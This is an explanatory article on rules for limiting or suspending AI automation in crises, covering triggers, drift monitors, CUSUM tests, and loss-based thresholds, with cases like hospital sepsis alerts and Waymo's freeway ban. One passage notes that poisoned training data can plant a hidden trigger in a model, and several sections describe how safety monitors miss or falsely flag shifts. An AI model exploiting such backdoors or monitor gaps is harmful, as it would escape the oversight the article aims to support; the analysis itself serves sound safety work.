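# Rules for Limiting or Suspending AI Automation in a Crisis

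## What crisis rules for automated systems are

A crisis rule changes what an automated system may do once conditions become abnormal. Most such rules restrict the system by handing a decision to a person, confining the system to part of its work, or switching it off. A few give it more freedom. Crisis rules matter wherever software has taken over choices that people used to make one at a time. Trading programs place and cancel orders on exchanges, driverless taxis decide when to cross a junction, controllers balance supply and demand on a power grid, and hospital software scans patient records and alerts nurses to likely infections. These are automated environments, where machines make decisions so fast or in such numbers that people can supervise the overall process but cannot make each decision themselves.

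### The operating envelope, and what happens outside it

Every automated system has an operating envelope, the range of conditions in which its makers have shown that it works. The car industry has the most developed version, called the operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines it as the conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function", with limits on place, weather and time of day as examples. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully driverless systems in June 2026. The draft required manufacturers to describe the geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and traffic they had designed a vehicle for, according to the law firm Sidley's *A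 New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

Under the safety guidance in the University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, the developer should also demonstrate that the vehicle drives safely inside the envelope and detects when the conditions no longer hold. The vehicle must then reach a safe state, meaning a condition it can maintain with acceptable risk. It can do so by handing control to a driver or by bringing itself to what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, such as a stop at the roadside.

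The edge of the envelope is harder to draw for a system that learns from data, because it depends partly on the statistics of the training data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model receives in use and the data on which its developers trained and tested it. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* defines it formally for medical models as a difference between training and test in the joint probability distribution of the inputs x and outputs y: P_train(x, y) ≠ P_test(x, y). This can happen because the inputs change, as when a hospital suddenly admits far sicker patients, or because the same inputs come to indicate different outputs, as when a fever and a fast pulse point to a new virus instead of a bacterial infection.

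Much of this shift is normally local. If one hospital replaces its laboratory equipment, its model may start making errors while the model at a hospital across town works as before. A crisis can push many systems out of their operating envelopes in the same week and for the same reason, so nearby hospitals that might have helped have the same problem.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in the three weeks before and after each hospital's first Covid-19 case. The number of patients across the 24 hospitals fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, yet daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020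 after nurses reported that there were too many.

The hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and some of the extra alerts may have been right. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their figures establish that alerts and the work they caused jumped across the hospitals, but not that the system failed across them. The jump was clearer in large hospitals than in small ones.

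Around 35% of the banks surveyed for the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) said that the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine learning models. The survey covered 26 banks with about 88% of UK bank assets, but it did not establish how large the harm was.

Emergency measures can cause a further shift. *Why Robustness Is Key to Deploying AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a widely used University of Washington model of Covid deaths. Each new public-health measure changed how many people fell ill, which the model had to predict, and changes in testing altered the data going into it. In finance, the systems also react to one another. The economist Danielsson (2024) used a game-theoretic model to argue that AI amplifies existing weaknesses and makes crises faster and more severe,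 because of shared data, speed and the incentive to act as others act.

### The five parts of a crisis rule

A complete crisis rule has a trigger, a threshold, an action, a person or body with authority, and a condition for resuming normal operation. A hypothetical water plant shows how these parts fit together.

The plant draws from a river. An AI controller sets the dose of coagulant, a chemical that makes dirt clump so that filters can catch it, and its training data come from six years without a serious flood. The trigger is the cloudiness of the incoming water. The threshold is a reading of 400 units for ten minutes, just under the highest value in the training data. When the river crosses that line, the action is suspension: the controller loses its power to change the dose, although its advice stays on the screen. A plain dosing table takes over as the fallback, and an operator corrects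 it from hourly samples. As for authority, the suspension is automatic, the shift supervisor may order it earlier on a flood warning, and only the chief engineer may end it. The resumption threshold is a full day below 200 units, during which the controller's advice must also agree with the laboratory's own doses. (The gap between 400 and 200 keeps the controller from switching on and off while the river hovers around a single value.)

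Real rules specify some parts more fully than others. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices cross a published limit, whereas a person has to decide to use a kill switch. At Michigan, the trigger was complaints from the hospital wards.

California's action against the driverless-taxi company Waymo in November 2026 has all five parts, but its threshold is a legal judgement, whereas the water plant's is a number. The trigger was a series of incidents. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (ABC News, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction zone on November 5, after similar incidents in May, and that another Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic on November 6. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles held the authority, and the threshold was its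 finding that the recurring construction-zone incursions posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department took partial action, barring driverless operation and testing on California freeways only, and will lift the ban when Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. Waymo went further and stopped commercial freeway rides in every market that had them, but continued tests with trained specialists behind the wheel.

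### An outside shock or a fault in the AI

The flood at the water plant and the Waymo incursions are different kinds of crisis. In the flood, the controller works as its engineers intended, but conditions have changed around it. The incursions on the California freeways happened in fairly ordinary conditions, since road works are part of driving, and the defect was in the automated driving.

Whether the crisis comes from an outside shock or from the AI itself affects every part of the rule. After an outside shock, suspending the AI removes capacity just when demand for it may be highest, and the people who must take over are dealing with the same shock. Suspension is justified only if the fallback copes better with the new conditions than the AI does. The AI can resume when conditions return to the range it was tested for, or when new tests widen that range. If the AI caused the crisis, suspending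 it can remove the source of harm, and staff elsewhere may have time to help. Someone then has to find and repair the fault before the AI resumes, because waiting for conditions to improve won't fix it.

But stopping an automated system does not fix every internal fault. On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan and could not move. Reuters (2026) reported that police blamed a "system failure" and that at least 100 vehicles were affected. An order to stop would not have helped, because the failure was that the cars had stopped. The city needed a way to get them moving or tow them away. S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses* reported that China later suspended new licences for autonomous vehicles. The suspension limits how many more cars could fail in this way, but it does not clear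 stopped cars from the road.

Faults in an AI may also come in runs, which is a reason to react to small ones. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent might misread a test result and edit the wrong file, and the misleading output of that edit can then spoil its next diagnosis. To see whether such chains are common enough to predict, the researchers compared models with and without a memory of recent incidents. Memory improved forecasts on held-out data from both of their datasets. The evidence is early, since one test set contained only 52 incidents and the researchers call their labels provisional. If the pattern holds, an agent's recent errors are a usable trigger for human intervention, and waiting for a serious error means intervening too late.

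Many crises mix the two kinds. In December 2025, a blackout darkened traffic signals in San Francisco, and Waymo cars then stalled. The shock came from outside the fleet, but the stalled cars also exposed a weakness in how the fleet handled it.

### Four modes of human authority

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) makes the most general case for limiting AI in a crisis. It covers critical infrastructure such as power, water and transport, and focuses on embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Designers typically build AI to handle "statistically representable uncertainty", which is variation that past data can describe. For example, a grid controller can learn how demand varies with temperature from thousands of days of data. But crises also include events that past data can't describe, including risks that nobody imagined and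 some whose causes stay unclear even in hindsight.

Sharma and Pursiainen write that when such an event reaches an automated system, the system may fail to act, fall back on a brittle routine, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. The damage can then spread through infrastructure. Other services depend on electricity and communications, so a small failure in either can grow into outages far from where it began. An attacker can also corrupt a model's training data so that the model seems normal until a hidden signal makes it misbehave.

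Their answer is to divide authority in four ways, according to the task and the stakes.

| Mode | What people do | Where Sharma and Pursiainen would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation | Set safety limits and fallbacks beforehand; take no part in routine decisions | Routine operation, and stabilisation within milliseconds, such as balancing a grid or halting a cascade of electrical failures |
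| Human on the loop | Watch, and interrupt or override if needed | Steady running and predictive maintenance |
| Human in the loop | Approve each high-impact action before it happens | Restoring or reconfiguring a service, where a mistake could do major harm |
| Human in command | Set goals, limits and the points at which a matter goes to higher authority | Unexpected crises, large-scale failures and disaster recovery |

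The important distinction is between a human on the loop and a human in the loop. A system with a human on the loop proceeds unless that person intervenes, while a system with a human in the loop waits for that person's approval. An overloaded supervisor therefore lets errors through in the first case and delays urgent work in the second.

The scheme can leave a system autonomous even as danger grows. In a cascading electrical failure, for example, Sharma and Pursiainen leave the first response to the machine because people are physically too slow. They expect one system to switch between modes, or to run several at once for different functions. Their argument is conceptual and draws on EU law, technical standards and crisis research. They ran no experiment and give no measured point at which a system should switch modes.

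### Whether autonomy should shrink as conditions worsen

The usual view is that automation should be limited in a crisis, because a model deserves less trust the further conditions move from its training data. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) adds that AI is difficult to rely on in interconnected shocks, because decisions then rest on incomplete or unreliable information and involve hard moral choices. It still suggests a supporting role for AI where urgency and the volume of data overwhelm people.

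The opposing case starts from that concession. People are slowest and most overloaded in a crisis, so it may be a mistake to take work away from machines then. Sharma and Pursiainen themselves accept that stress narrows attention and increases misjudgement. *SoK* (2026), a survey of advanced AI and security in critical infrastructure, warns that "nominal authority may not guarantee effective control during incidents", partly because operators rely too heavily on the AI's output. Danielsson, for example, wants financial authorities to build their own automated crisis facilities.

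The US military's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons applies a version of this reasoning. It requires senior officials to review certain systems. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported that the directive exempts some operator-supervised defences against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack involves more incoming weapons than a crew could handle one by one. An update of the directive is pending, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

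Experiments have also tested adaptive automation, which a study for the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, defines as a real-time change in the degree of automation, triggered by conditions such as high operator workload or poor performance. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) pooled 35 studies comparing it with fixed automation or manual control. Workload fell by about 0.50 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.75), task performance improved by about 0.35 (0.10 to 0.60), and the handling of failures improved by about 0.30 (0.05 to 0.55). The gains tended to be largest in fast, high-risk work such as aviation. They were smallest and least consistent when a drop in the operator's performance triggered the switch. Some studies warned that people may fail to step in because they expect the automation to handle the problem.

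These results are good evidence that well-timed automation relieves an overloaded person. They are weaker evidence about a crisis, because the surges of work that Johnson describes strain the operator, while a flood or a pandemic can also strain the automation. At the hypothetical water plant, the operator who takes over dosing must also deal with flooded pumps and a ringing telephone, while the controller is estimating doses for water unlike any in its data. Whether suspending the controller helps or does harm depends on which would make fewer serious mistakes, the operator with the dosing table or the controller. The plant would need to test both under flood conditions in advance to find out.

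## Detecting that conditions are no longer normal

A plant that has tested its fallback still needs a way to tell when to use it. The water plant has an easy trigger, because floods make river water cloudy and a sensor can measure cloudiness continuously. Few automated systems have a single reading that tracks danger so closely, so most operators must rely on less direct evidence, which may arrive late or be incomplete.

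### Six kinds of trigger

| Trigger | What operators measure | How fast it reacts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual inputs | How far incoming data differ from the training data | Seconds for one case, days or weeks for a gradual change | Alarms on harmless changes; can miss a change in what the same inputs mean |
| Falling accuracy | The share of recent decisions that proved wrong | Only once the true outcomes are known | Arrives late; averages can hide a local failure |
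| Rising model uncertainty | The model's confidence in its own answers | At once | A model can be confident and wrong |
| Exit from the operating envelope | Place, weather, speed and similar readings against stated limits | Seconds | Covers only the conditions that somebody listed |
| Surge in requests for human help | Requests per hour against the staff available | Minutes | Comes when staff are already short; a system that does not register its error does not ask |
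| Official declaration of emergency | An announcement by a public authority | Hours to weeks | Too slow for sudden events; may cover the wrong area |

Falling accuracy seems the most direct of these signals because it measures the harm itself, but operators can't detect it until they know the correct answers. If a model predicts whether patients will die within two weeks, its operators must wait two weeks to score it. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical AI degrades, warns that correct answers in medicine are often late, expensive or impractical to collect.

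A model's accuracy can also stay steady while conditions change. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Ontario. Their classifier's average accuracy score barely changed during the first Covid wave, but a test on the images and the model's outputs detected the shift, though with a delay. A steady average may mean that the shift did no harm, or that it made only some diagnoses less accurate. When the researchers simulated shifts in the data, scores for individual diagnoses changed more than the averages did.

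Software can check the operating envelope many times a second by comparing the rain or the car's position with a written limit. But checking the rain won't detect a traffic signal outage. Each condition can also be within its limit while the combination is one that nobody tested.

A surge in help requests is a useful signal because it measures the load on the people who serve as the fallback, and Waymo now has an alert for it. However, if a blackout also takes down the mobile network, the count can be misleadingly low because cars cannot send requests. A sudden stop in requests should therefore also count as a trigger.

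An official declaration can come before the data changes, as when a water plant receives a flood warning a day before the flood. But authorities declare emergencies for their own purposes, such as releasing money or legal powers, so the timing may not suit an automated system.

### The cumulative-sum test

Several of these triggers produce a stream of readings, and the operator has to decide whether a run of high readings is more than a chance occurrence. The simplest rule is to raise an alarm when any single reading is extreme, say three standard deviations above normal. That rule is poor at detecting a modest but persistent rise. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, detects such a rise better because it adds up the amounts by which successive readings exceed normal.

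The operator first converts each reading into x(t), the number of standard deviations above the normal average. The running total S starts at zero and follows the rule

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

with an alarm when S(t) exceeds h. The allowance k is subtracted at every step, so that small fluctuations do not build up. The floor at zero keeps a long quiet spell from storing up credit that would offset a later rise.

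Suppose a hospital normally has 40 alerts a day, with a standard deviation of 10, and the number jumps to 55 and stays there. Each reading is then 1.5 standard deviations above normal. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the total S rises from 0 by 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 each day. It equals h on the fifth day and exceeds it on the sixth, which triggers the alarm. The three-standard-deviation rule would not trigger an alarm, because 55 is below its threshold of 70 alerts.

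The best k is half the shift that the operator wants to detect, as Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains. The usual value of 0.5 therefore suits a shift of one standard deviation. The choice of h trades delay against false alarms, and statisticians describe the trade with the average run length, the average number of readings before an alarm. These values, for k = 0.5 and a test that looks only for increases, come from tables by the software company SAS:

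| h | No shift (false alarm) | Shift of 1 | Shift of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 335 | 8.4 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 931 | 10.4 | 5.8 |
| 6 | 2,553 | 12.4 | 6.8 |

Raising h by one delays the alarm by about two readings when the shift is one standard deviation, but it makes false alarms nearly three times rarer. With hourly readings, moving from h = 5 to h = 6 delays the alarm by about two hours and lengthens the average gap between false alarms from 39 days to 106. A shift of 1.5 standard deviations takes an average of 5.8 steps to detect, not exactly six, because real readings fluctuate. The right h depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed one.

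JMP, a maker of statistics software, compares a two-sided cumulative sum test with a chart that judges each reading alone. The test takes 10.4 readings on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation, while the chart takes 44, even though the chart also gives more false alarms.

Standard run-length tables assume that normal readings are independent, but real data often have daily cycles and slow trends, which cause many more false alarms. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) reports thresholds set on shuffled data, which removes any pattern over time. On two real streams in their original order, those thresholds gave false alarms in 68% to 99% of runs. Thresholds set on time-ordered data fixed the false alarms but left almost no power to detect the target fault.

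*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found that the population stability index, a widely used measure of changes in data, gave frequent false alarms when a batch held fewer than about 200 cases. A standard correction for repeated testing reduced false alarms across the methods tested, but often caused them to miss real changes. Too many alarms can lead engineers to ignore them or switch them off.

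### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

Any such test based on unusual inputs or model uncertainty needs a numerical score for how unusual an input is. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. The simplest uncertainty score is the highest probability the model gives to any answer. If a model gives a 97% probability that a picture shows a cat, the score is 0.97, and a system might refer any input that scores below 0.6 to a person.

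Distance scores use the model's features, the internal numbers into which it converts an input. A common one is the Mahalanobis distance d:

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the list of features for the new case, μ is the average for the nearest class in the training data, and Σ describes how much the features vary and how much they vary together. With a single feature, d is the number of standard deviations from the average. With several, d is also large for unusual combinations. Pulse normally rises with temperature, so a high fever with a slow pulse is far from the average even if nurses see each reading every day.

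*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither approach measures what operators want to know. A classifier learns whatever separates the classes in its training data, and may learn nothing that would set a new class apart. The researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. Its training had not required the features that distinguish dogs from cats, so the two overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from familiar pictures with a score of 0.537, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In larger image models, using only the most relevant features raised the score by more than ten percentage points on average. But the relevant features differed from one shift to the next, and nobody knows before a crisis which ones will be relevant.

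That criticism applies most strongly when a system judges one input at a time. Scores work better on batches, but they don't reliably distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested 15 standard scores on 14 shifts, using batches of 128 cases and models that make predictions from tables of data. Accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points in seven of the shifts, which the researchers classed as harmful. They set every score to give 5% false alarms in normal conditions.

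The simple confidence score flagged at least 96% of batches in six of the seven harmful shifts, but it also flagged between 22% and 100% of batches in the harmless ones. On one dataset, the model's accuracy rose by 9.4 points after the shift, yet 12 of the 15 scores still raised an alarm almost every time.

Nguyen and colleagues also propose a new test. It briefly retrains the last stage of the model to contradict its own answers on the new batch while staying right on a set of known cases. If the model can easily do both, the new batch is probably unlike the data it was trained on. The test caught at least 99% of batches in six of the harmful shifts. It raised no alarm at least 92% of the time in four of the harmless shifts, but nearly always gave a false alarm in two other harmless ones. These figures use the better of two models on each dataset, which makes the method look better. The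 researchers also prove that no monitor of this type can track harm perfectly, because accuracy depends on how many cases fall where the model makes mistakes, while the monitor responds to changes anywhere in the data.

Tests in other fields support the same conclusion. In *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026), which covers AI for mobile networks, an alarm based on unusual inputs went off in 43% of windows for one harmless change and 13% for one severe failure. A monitor that estimated the model's error directly went off in 82% of harmful windows and 9% of harmless ones. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal features of two chest X-ray models in ways that left every output unchanged. A monitor on the features gave an alarm all six times, while a monitor on the outputs never did.

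These results favour estimating error over measuring novelty where possible, but operators often can't estimate error well without the true answers. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten methods of predicting accuracy from unlabelled data, using 29 datasets and 1,444 models. It found that the methods worked for some changes in the data, such as artificial image corruption, but not across complex real-world changes.

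The choice of detector also depends on the model. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, ran 21 detectors on 56 versions of the same image network, each trained differently, and no detector was best for all of them. On average, detection got slightly worse as training methods raised accuracy above the usual level. An operator who installs a more accurate model should therefore test the detector again.

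### Sepsis alerts in spring 2020

The standard example of a crisis rule for clinical AI remains the University of Michigan hospital's decision in April 2020 to switch off the Epic Sepsis Model, prompted by nurses' complaints about its alerts. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to a medical journal, describes the decision. According to the letter, the pandemic had "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis". The hospital's AI governing committee, chaired by one of the letter's authors, made the decision. The letter gives no alert counts.

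Wong and colleagues supplied them afterwards, for 24 hospitals in four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020. They lined the hospitals up by the date of the first Covid case, set the alert threshold at a score of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day. The hospitals changed quickly after the first week:

| Week beginning, days after first case | Patients | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
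|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | 10,189 | 894 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Michigan paused the alerts between three and four weeks after its first Covid patient. A cumulative-sum test on the weekly shares, with k = 0.5, h = 5 and the eight weeks before the first case as the baseline, gives an alarm in the week beginning on day 14. A statistical trigger might therefore have flagged the problem about a week before the nurses did. The same test on the raw number of alerts gives its alarm a week later, because the fall in patient numbers masked the rise. This calculation was done in hindsight on pooled figures, but it shows that dividing by the number of patients can change how early the alarm comes.

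Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts spurious, but the counts alone can't show whether they were. Karandeep Singh of Michigan belonged to both groups of researchers. There was also a reason to pause the alerts even if they were right, since correct alerts still disrupt a ward that lacks the staff to answer them, and many hospitals had built their sepsis procedures around bacterial infection. Neither publication measured whether patients did better or worse once the alerts stopped.

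The model also missed cases before the pandemic. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* describes a Michigan study of almost 40,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. A monitor that compares this week with last year would have treated that performance as normal.

Monitoring has improved since, but unevenly. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of hospital AI, reports that 58.1% of US hospitals in a national sample monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, but most of these did not continuously check for changes in the data. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends tracking how often AI gives alerts and how often doctors override them, which would quantify complaints like those of the Michigan nurses. *Clinical AI Beyond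 Development*, a review of studies, found monitoring more useful where hospitals had tied it to corrective steps and made someone responsible for it. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* found little mature evidence from routine care.

The more advanced work is still mostly retrospective. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that works without data on patient outcomes and ran it on the records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals. They found no shift when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data, but when they used a 14-day window, moved forward one day at a time, they found one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. A rule tied to the lockdown might have taken effect just as early. Updating the model when the monitor detected a shift improved the model's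 performance during the pandemic, which suggests that suspension may not be the only response.

### What one system's monitor can miss

A crisis may change each system only slightly. Suppose it raises the daily alert rate at each of 16 hospitals by a quarter of a standard deviation. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a hospital using only its own data would wait an average of 142 days for an alarm, according to the SAS tables. If the hospitals' ordinary fluctuations are independent, averaging the 16 readings cuts the standard deviation to a quarter, so the same rise equals one standard deviation of the pooled figure. The average wait falls to about 10 days, with false alarms no more frequent than at a single hospital.

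Pooling slows the detection of a local fault. If one hospital's rate rises by one standard deviation and the others stay unchanged, that hospital's own monitor detects the rise in 10 days, while the pooled monitor takes 142. A network therefore needs both kinds of monitor. The gain from pooling also shrinks when the hospitals' readings move together in normal times, as they do in every flu season.

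Small operators have the most to gain from pooling data, because detection often needs many cases. With samples of 500 X-rays, Kore and colleagues could not reliably detect even large simulated changes in the share of male patients. With 4,000, they detected a 40% increase. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) similarly found that larger samples raised the detection rate for satellite images. A small clinic can take months to make 4,000 X-rays, but several clinics together could collect them much sooner.

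Comparing sites also helps an operator interpret an alarm. An alarm at one hospital suggests a local fault, whereas alarms at most of the 16 hospitals in the same week suggest a common cause, in which case a fallback that relies on borrowed staff may fail. In 2020 nobody had this comparison in time. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* noted that 170 hospitals and care providers had introduced the sepsis tool since 2017 without any formal system for monitoring it across sites. Wong and colleagues published their pooled counts in November 2021, about 19 months after Michigan's pause.

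A shared alarm also raises the problem of who acts on it. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assured Autonomy* that a system should gain autonomy only when each warning signal has an action fixed in advance and a named person or body to escalate to. Michigan's committee could switch off Michigan's alerts, but the 24 hospitals belonged to four health systems, so a pooled alarm would have needed someone responsible for it in each system.

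## Setting the threshold for suspending automation

An alarm such as the cumulative-sum test can alert an operator that conditions have changed, but the decision to suspend the AI also depends on how much harm its mistakes do and how well the fallback would perform under the same conditions.

### The expected-loss rule

Suppose that an AI fails on a decision with probability p and that each failure causes a loss L. Its expected loss per decision is pL. The fallback costs F per decision on average, which covers wages, delays and the fallback's own mistakes. Suspending the AI lowers the expected loss when

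pL > F, or equivalently p > F/L.

If F = 2 and L = 100, the threshold is 2%. An AI that fails 1% of the time loses 1 per decision on average and should keep running. At 3% it loses 3, so the fallback is better.

Weather forecasters have used the same reasoning since at least the 1960s to decide when precautions are worthwhile. Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!* gives an example in which precautions cost a tenth of the damage that bad weather would do, so people should take them whenever the forecast probability exceeds 10%.

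A crisis can change all three quantities. Suppose that overloaded staff raise F from 2 to 10 and that each failure now does twice as much harm, so L = 200. The threshold rises to 5%. If the AI's failure rate has also risen from 1% to 4%, its expected loss has grown from 1 to 8, which is still less than the fallback's expected loss of 10. An operator who kept the old threshold of 2% would suspend the AI and increase the expected loss from 8 to 10. The threshold can also fall. If L had doubled while F stayed at 2, the threshold would have dropped to 1%.

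We can split F into a running cost c and the expected loss from the fallback's own failures, which happen with probability q. Then F = c + qL, and the threshold becomes q + c/L. The figures above fit c = 1 and q = 1% in normal times, and c = 2 and q = 4% in the crisis. When L is very large, c/L is close to zero, and the operator only needs to compare how often the AI and the fallback fail.

F also depends on how many systems stop at once. Rooftop solar panels in the United States were once required to switch off automatically during a grid disturbance. One house switching off hardly matters, but EPRI Journal's *How a Revised National Standard for Distributed Energy Resources* explains that outages may follow if many switch off together. The newer standard calls for equipment that can stay connected through brief disturbances and reconnect in stages after an outage. Price limits on exchanges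 raise a related worry, because traders may rush to sell before a halt.

Staff are usually the bottleneck. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model a service in which an AI decides most cases and sends the riskiest to human reviewers. Each case sent to a reviewer incurs a fee and delays the cases behind it in the queue. The best risk threshold for human review therefore rises as the backlog grows. It falls when the AI becomes less reliable, provided that the added risk outweighs the added congestion. They also show that no threshold works if cases too risky to automate arrive faster on average than reviewers can clear them, because either the queue grows without limit or unsafe decisions go through. The operator then has to find more staff or turn work away.

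In a simulation of content moderation, a fixed threshold had an average cost of 58.37, compared with 27.00 for a threshold that adjusted to the queue and 26.05 for one that adjusted to both the queue and the AI's reliability. Nearly all the reduction came from adjusting to the queue. The fixed threshold was a weak baseline, though. On average, only 0.22 cases were with the reviewers, which implies that fewer than 3% of cases reached them, and a better fixed threshold might have removed much of the difference.

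The rule also needs an estimate of p, ideally for each case. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used 750 audits of patient records to search for the policy that required the least human review while bringing an AI and its reviewers up to a target accuracy. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To meet a 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to setting a threshold, because much depends on whether the AI's stated confidence is lower when it is wrong.

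Chatrath and colleagues check the chosen policy on new cases from the same population, but a crisis would change that population. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) tries to address this problem for AI agents by combining a threshold calibrated on past runs with a drift alarm that it updates after each step.

### Averages and worst cases

The expected-loss rule treats a rare disaster and a steady run of small losses the same if their average losses are equal. A risk-sensitive rule gives more weight to the worst outcomes. The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), also known as expected shortfall. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) defines it as the expected loss in a given worst fraction of cases.

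Suppose an AI loses 1 in each of 99% of cases and 100 in each of the other 1%, while a fallback always loses 3. The AI's mean loss is 0.99 + 1 = 1.99, so it is better on average. The worst 5% of its cases are the 1% that lose 100 and another 4% that lose 1, so their average loss is (100 + 4 × 1)/5 = 20.8. The fallback is much better by this measure because its average loss is still 3.

For a loss X and a worst share α, the general formula, as given in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026), amounts to

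CVaR = the minimum over t of t + E[max(X − t, 0)]/α.

In the example, the minimum is at t = 1, where the value is 1 + 0.99/0.05 = 20.8. A common shortcut is to average every loss at or above the cut-off for the worst 5%. This gives the wrong answer here because the cut-off is a loss of 1, so the average includes every case and equals the ordinary mean of 1.99.

An AI system can stay within a safety limit on average and still far exceed it in its worst runs. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested AI controllers that steer simulated robots past hazards, with a limit of 25 on the safety violations in each run. One method averaged 19 on a navigation task, but its worst tenth of runs averaged 139. None of the nine combinations of method and navigation task kept the worst tenth within the limit.

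The strongest reason for a public rule to be cautious is that many systems may fail together. If 1,000 copies of the AI in the example each make one decision and fail independently, their total loss will be close to 1,990 and almost always below the 3,000 that the fallbacks would lose. If a shared fault makes them all fail at once, there is a 1% chance of losing 100,000. The mean loss is the same in both cases, but a city may not recover from the simultaneous failures, while a company can absorb the independent ones. In its protocol for deciding which jobs to keep in human hands, *When Not to Automate* (2026) also argues that the thresholds for automating should be conservative, because an organisation can automate a job later but can't quickly regain the knowledge and resilience it has lost.

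Limiting losses in the worst months means accepting more false alarms and a higher average loss. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) considers a hazard that strikes on one day in 30, with protection costing a tenth of the damage. The expected monthly loss was lowest when the forecaster gave false alarms on 8% of the days without the hazard. Minimizing losses in unusually bad months required false alarms on 23% of those days. On the skill curve that Stephenson assumed, this increase raised the share of hazards caught by warnings from about 47% to 75%.

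Someone also has to choose what share of the worst cases to compare, and that choice can determine whether the AI or the fallback comes out ahead. If the fallback in the example lost 15 instead of 3, it would still beat the AI over the worst 5% of cases, where the AI loses 20.8 on average, but not over the worst 10%, where the AI loses 10.9 on average. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this share usually comes from regulation or from trying several values. A legislature that writes "the worst 5%" into a rule should acknowledge that it is making a political choice about risk.

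The more serious objection is that the fallback can also fail. If it cost a fixed F, judging the AI by the worst share α of its outcomes would multiply the threshold by α, because all the failures would fall within that share. With α = 5%, a threshold of 2% would become 0.1%. But if the fallback fails with probability q, its worst outcomes have to be measured in the same way. When both failure rates are below α, the threshold is then q + αc/L. For the crisis figures above, that is 4% + 0.05%, or 4.05%. This kind of caution justifies paying far more to run a safer fallback, but it never justifies using one that makes more mistakes of the same severity.

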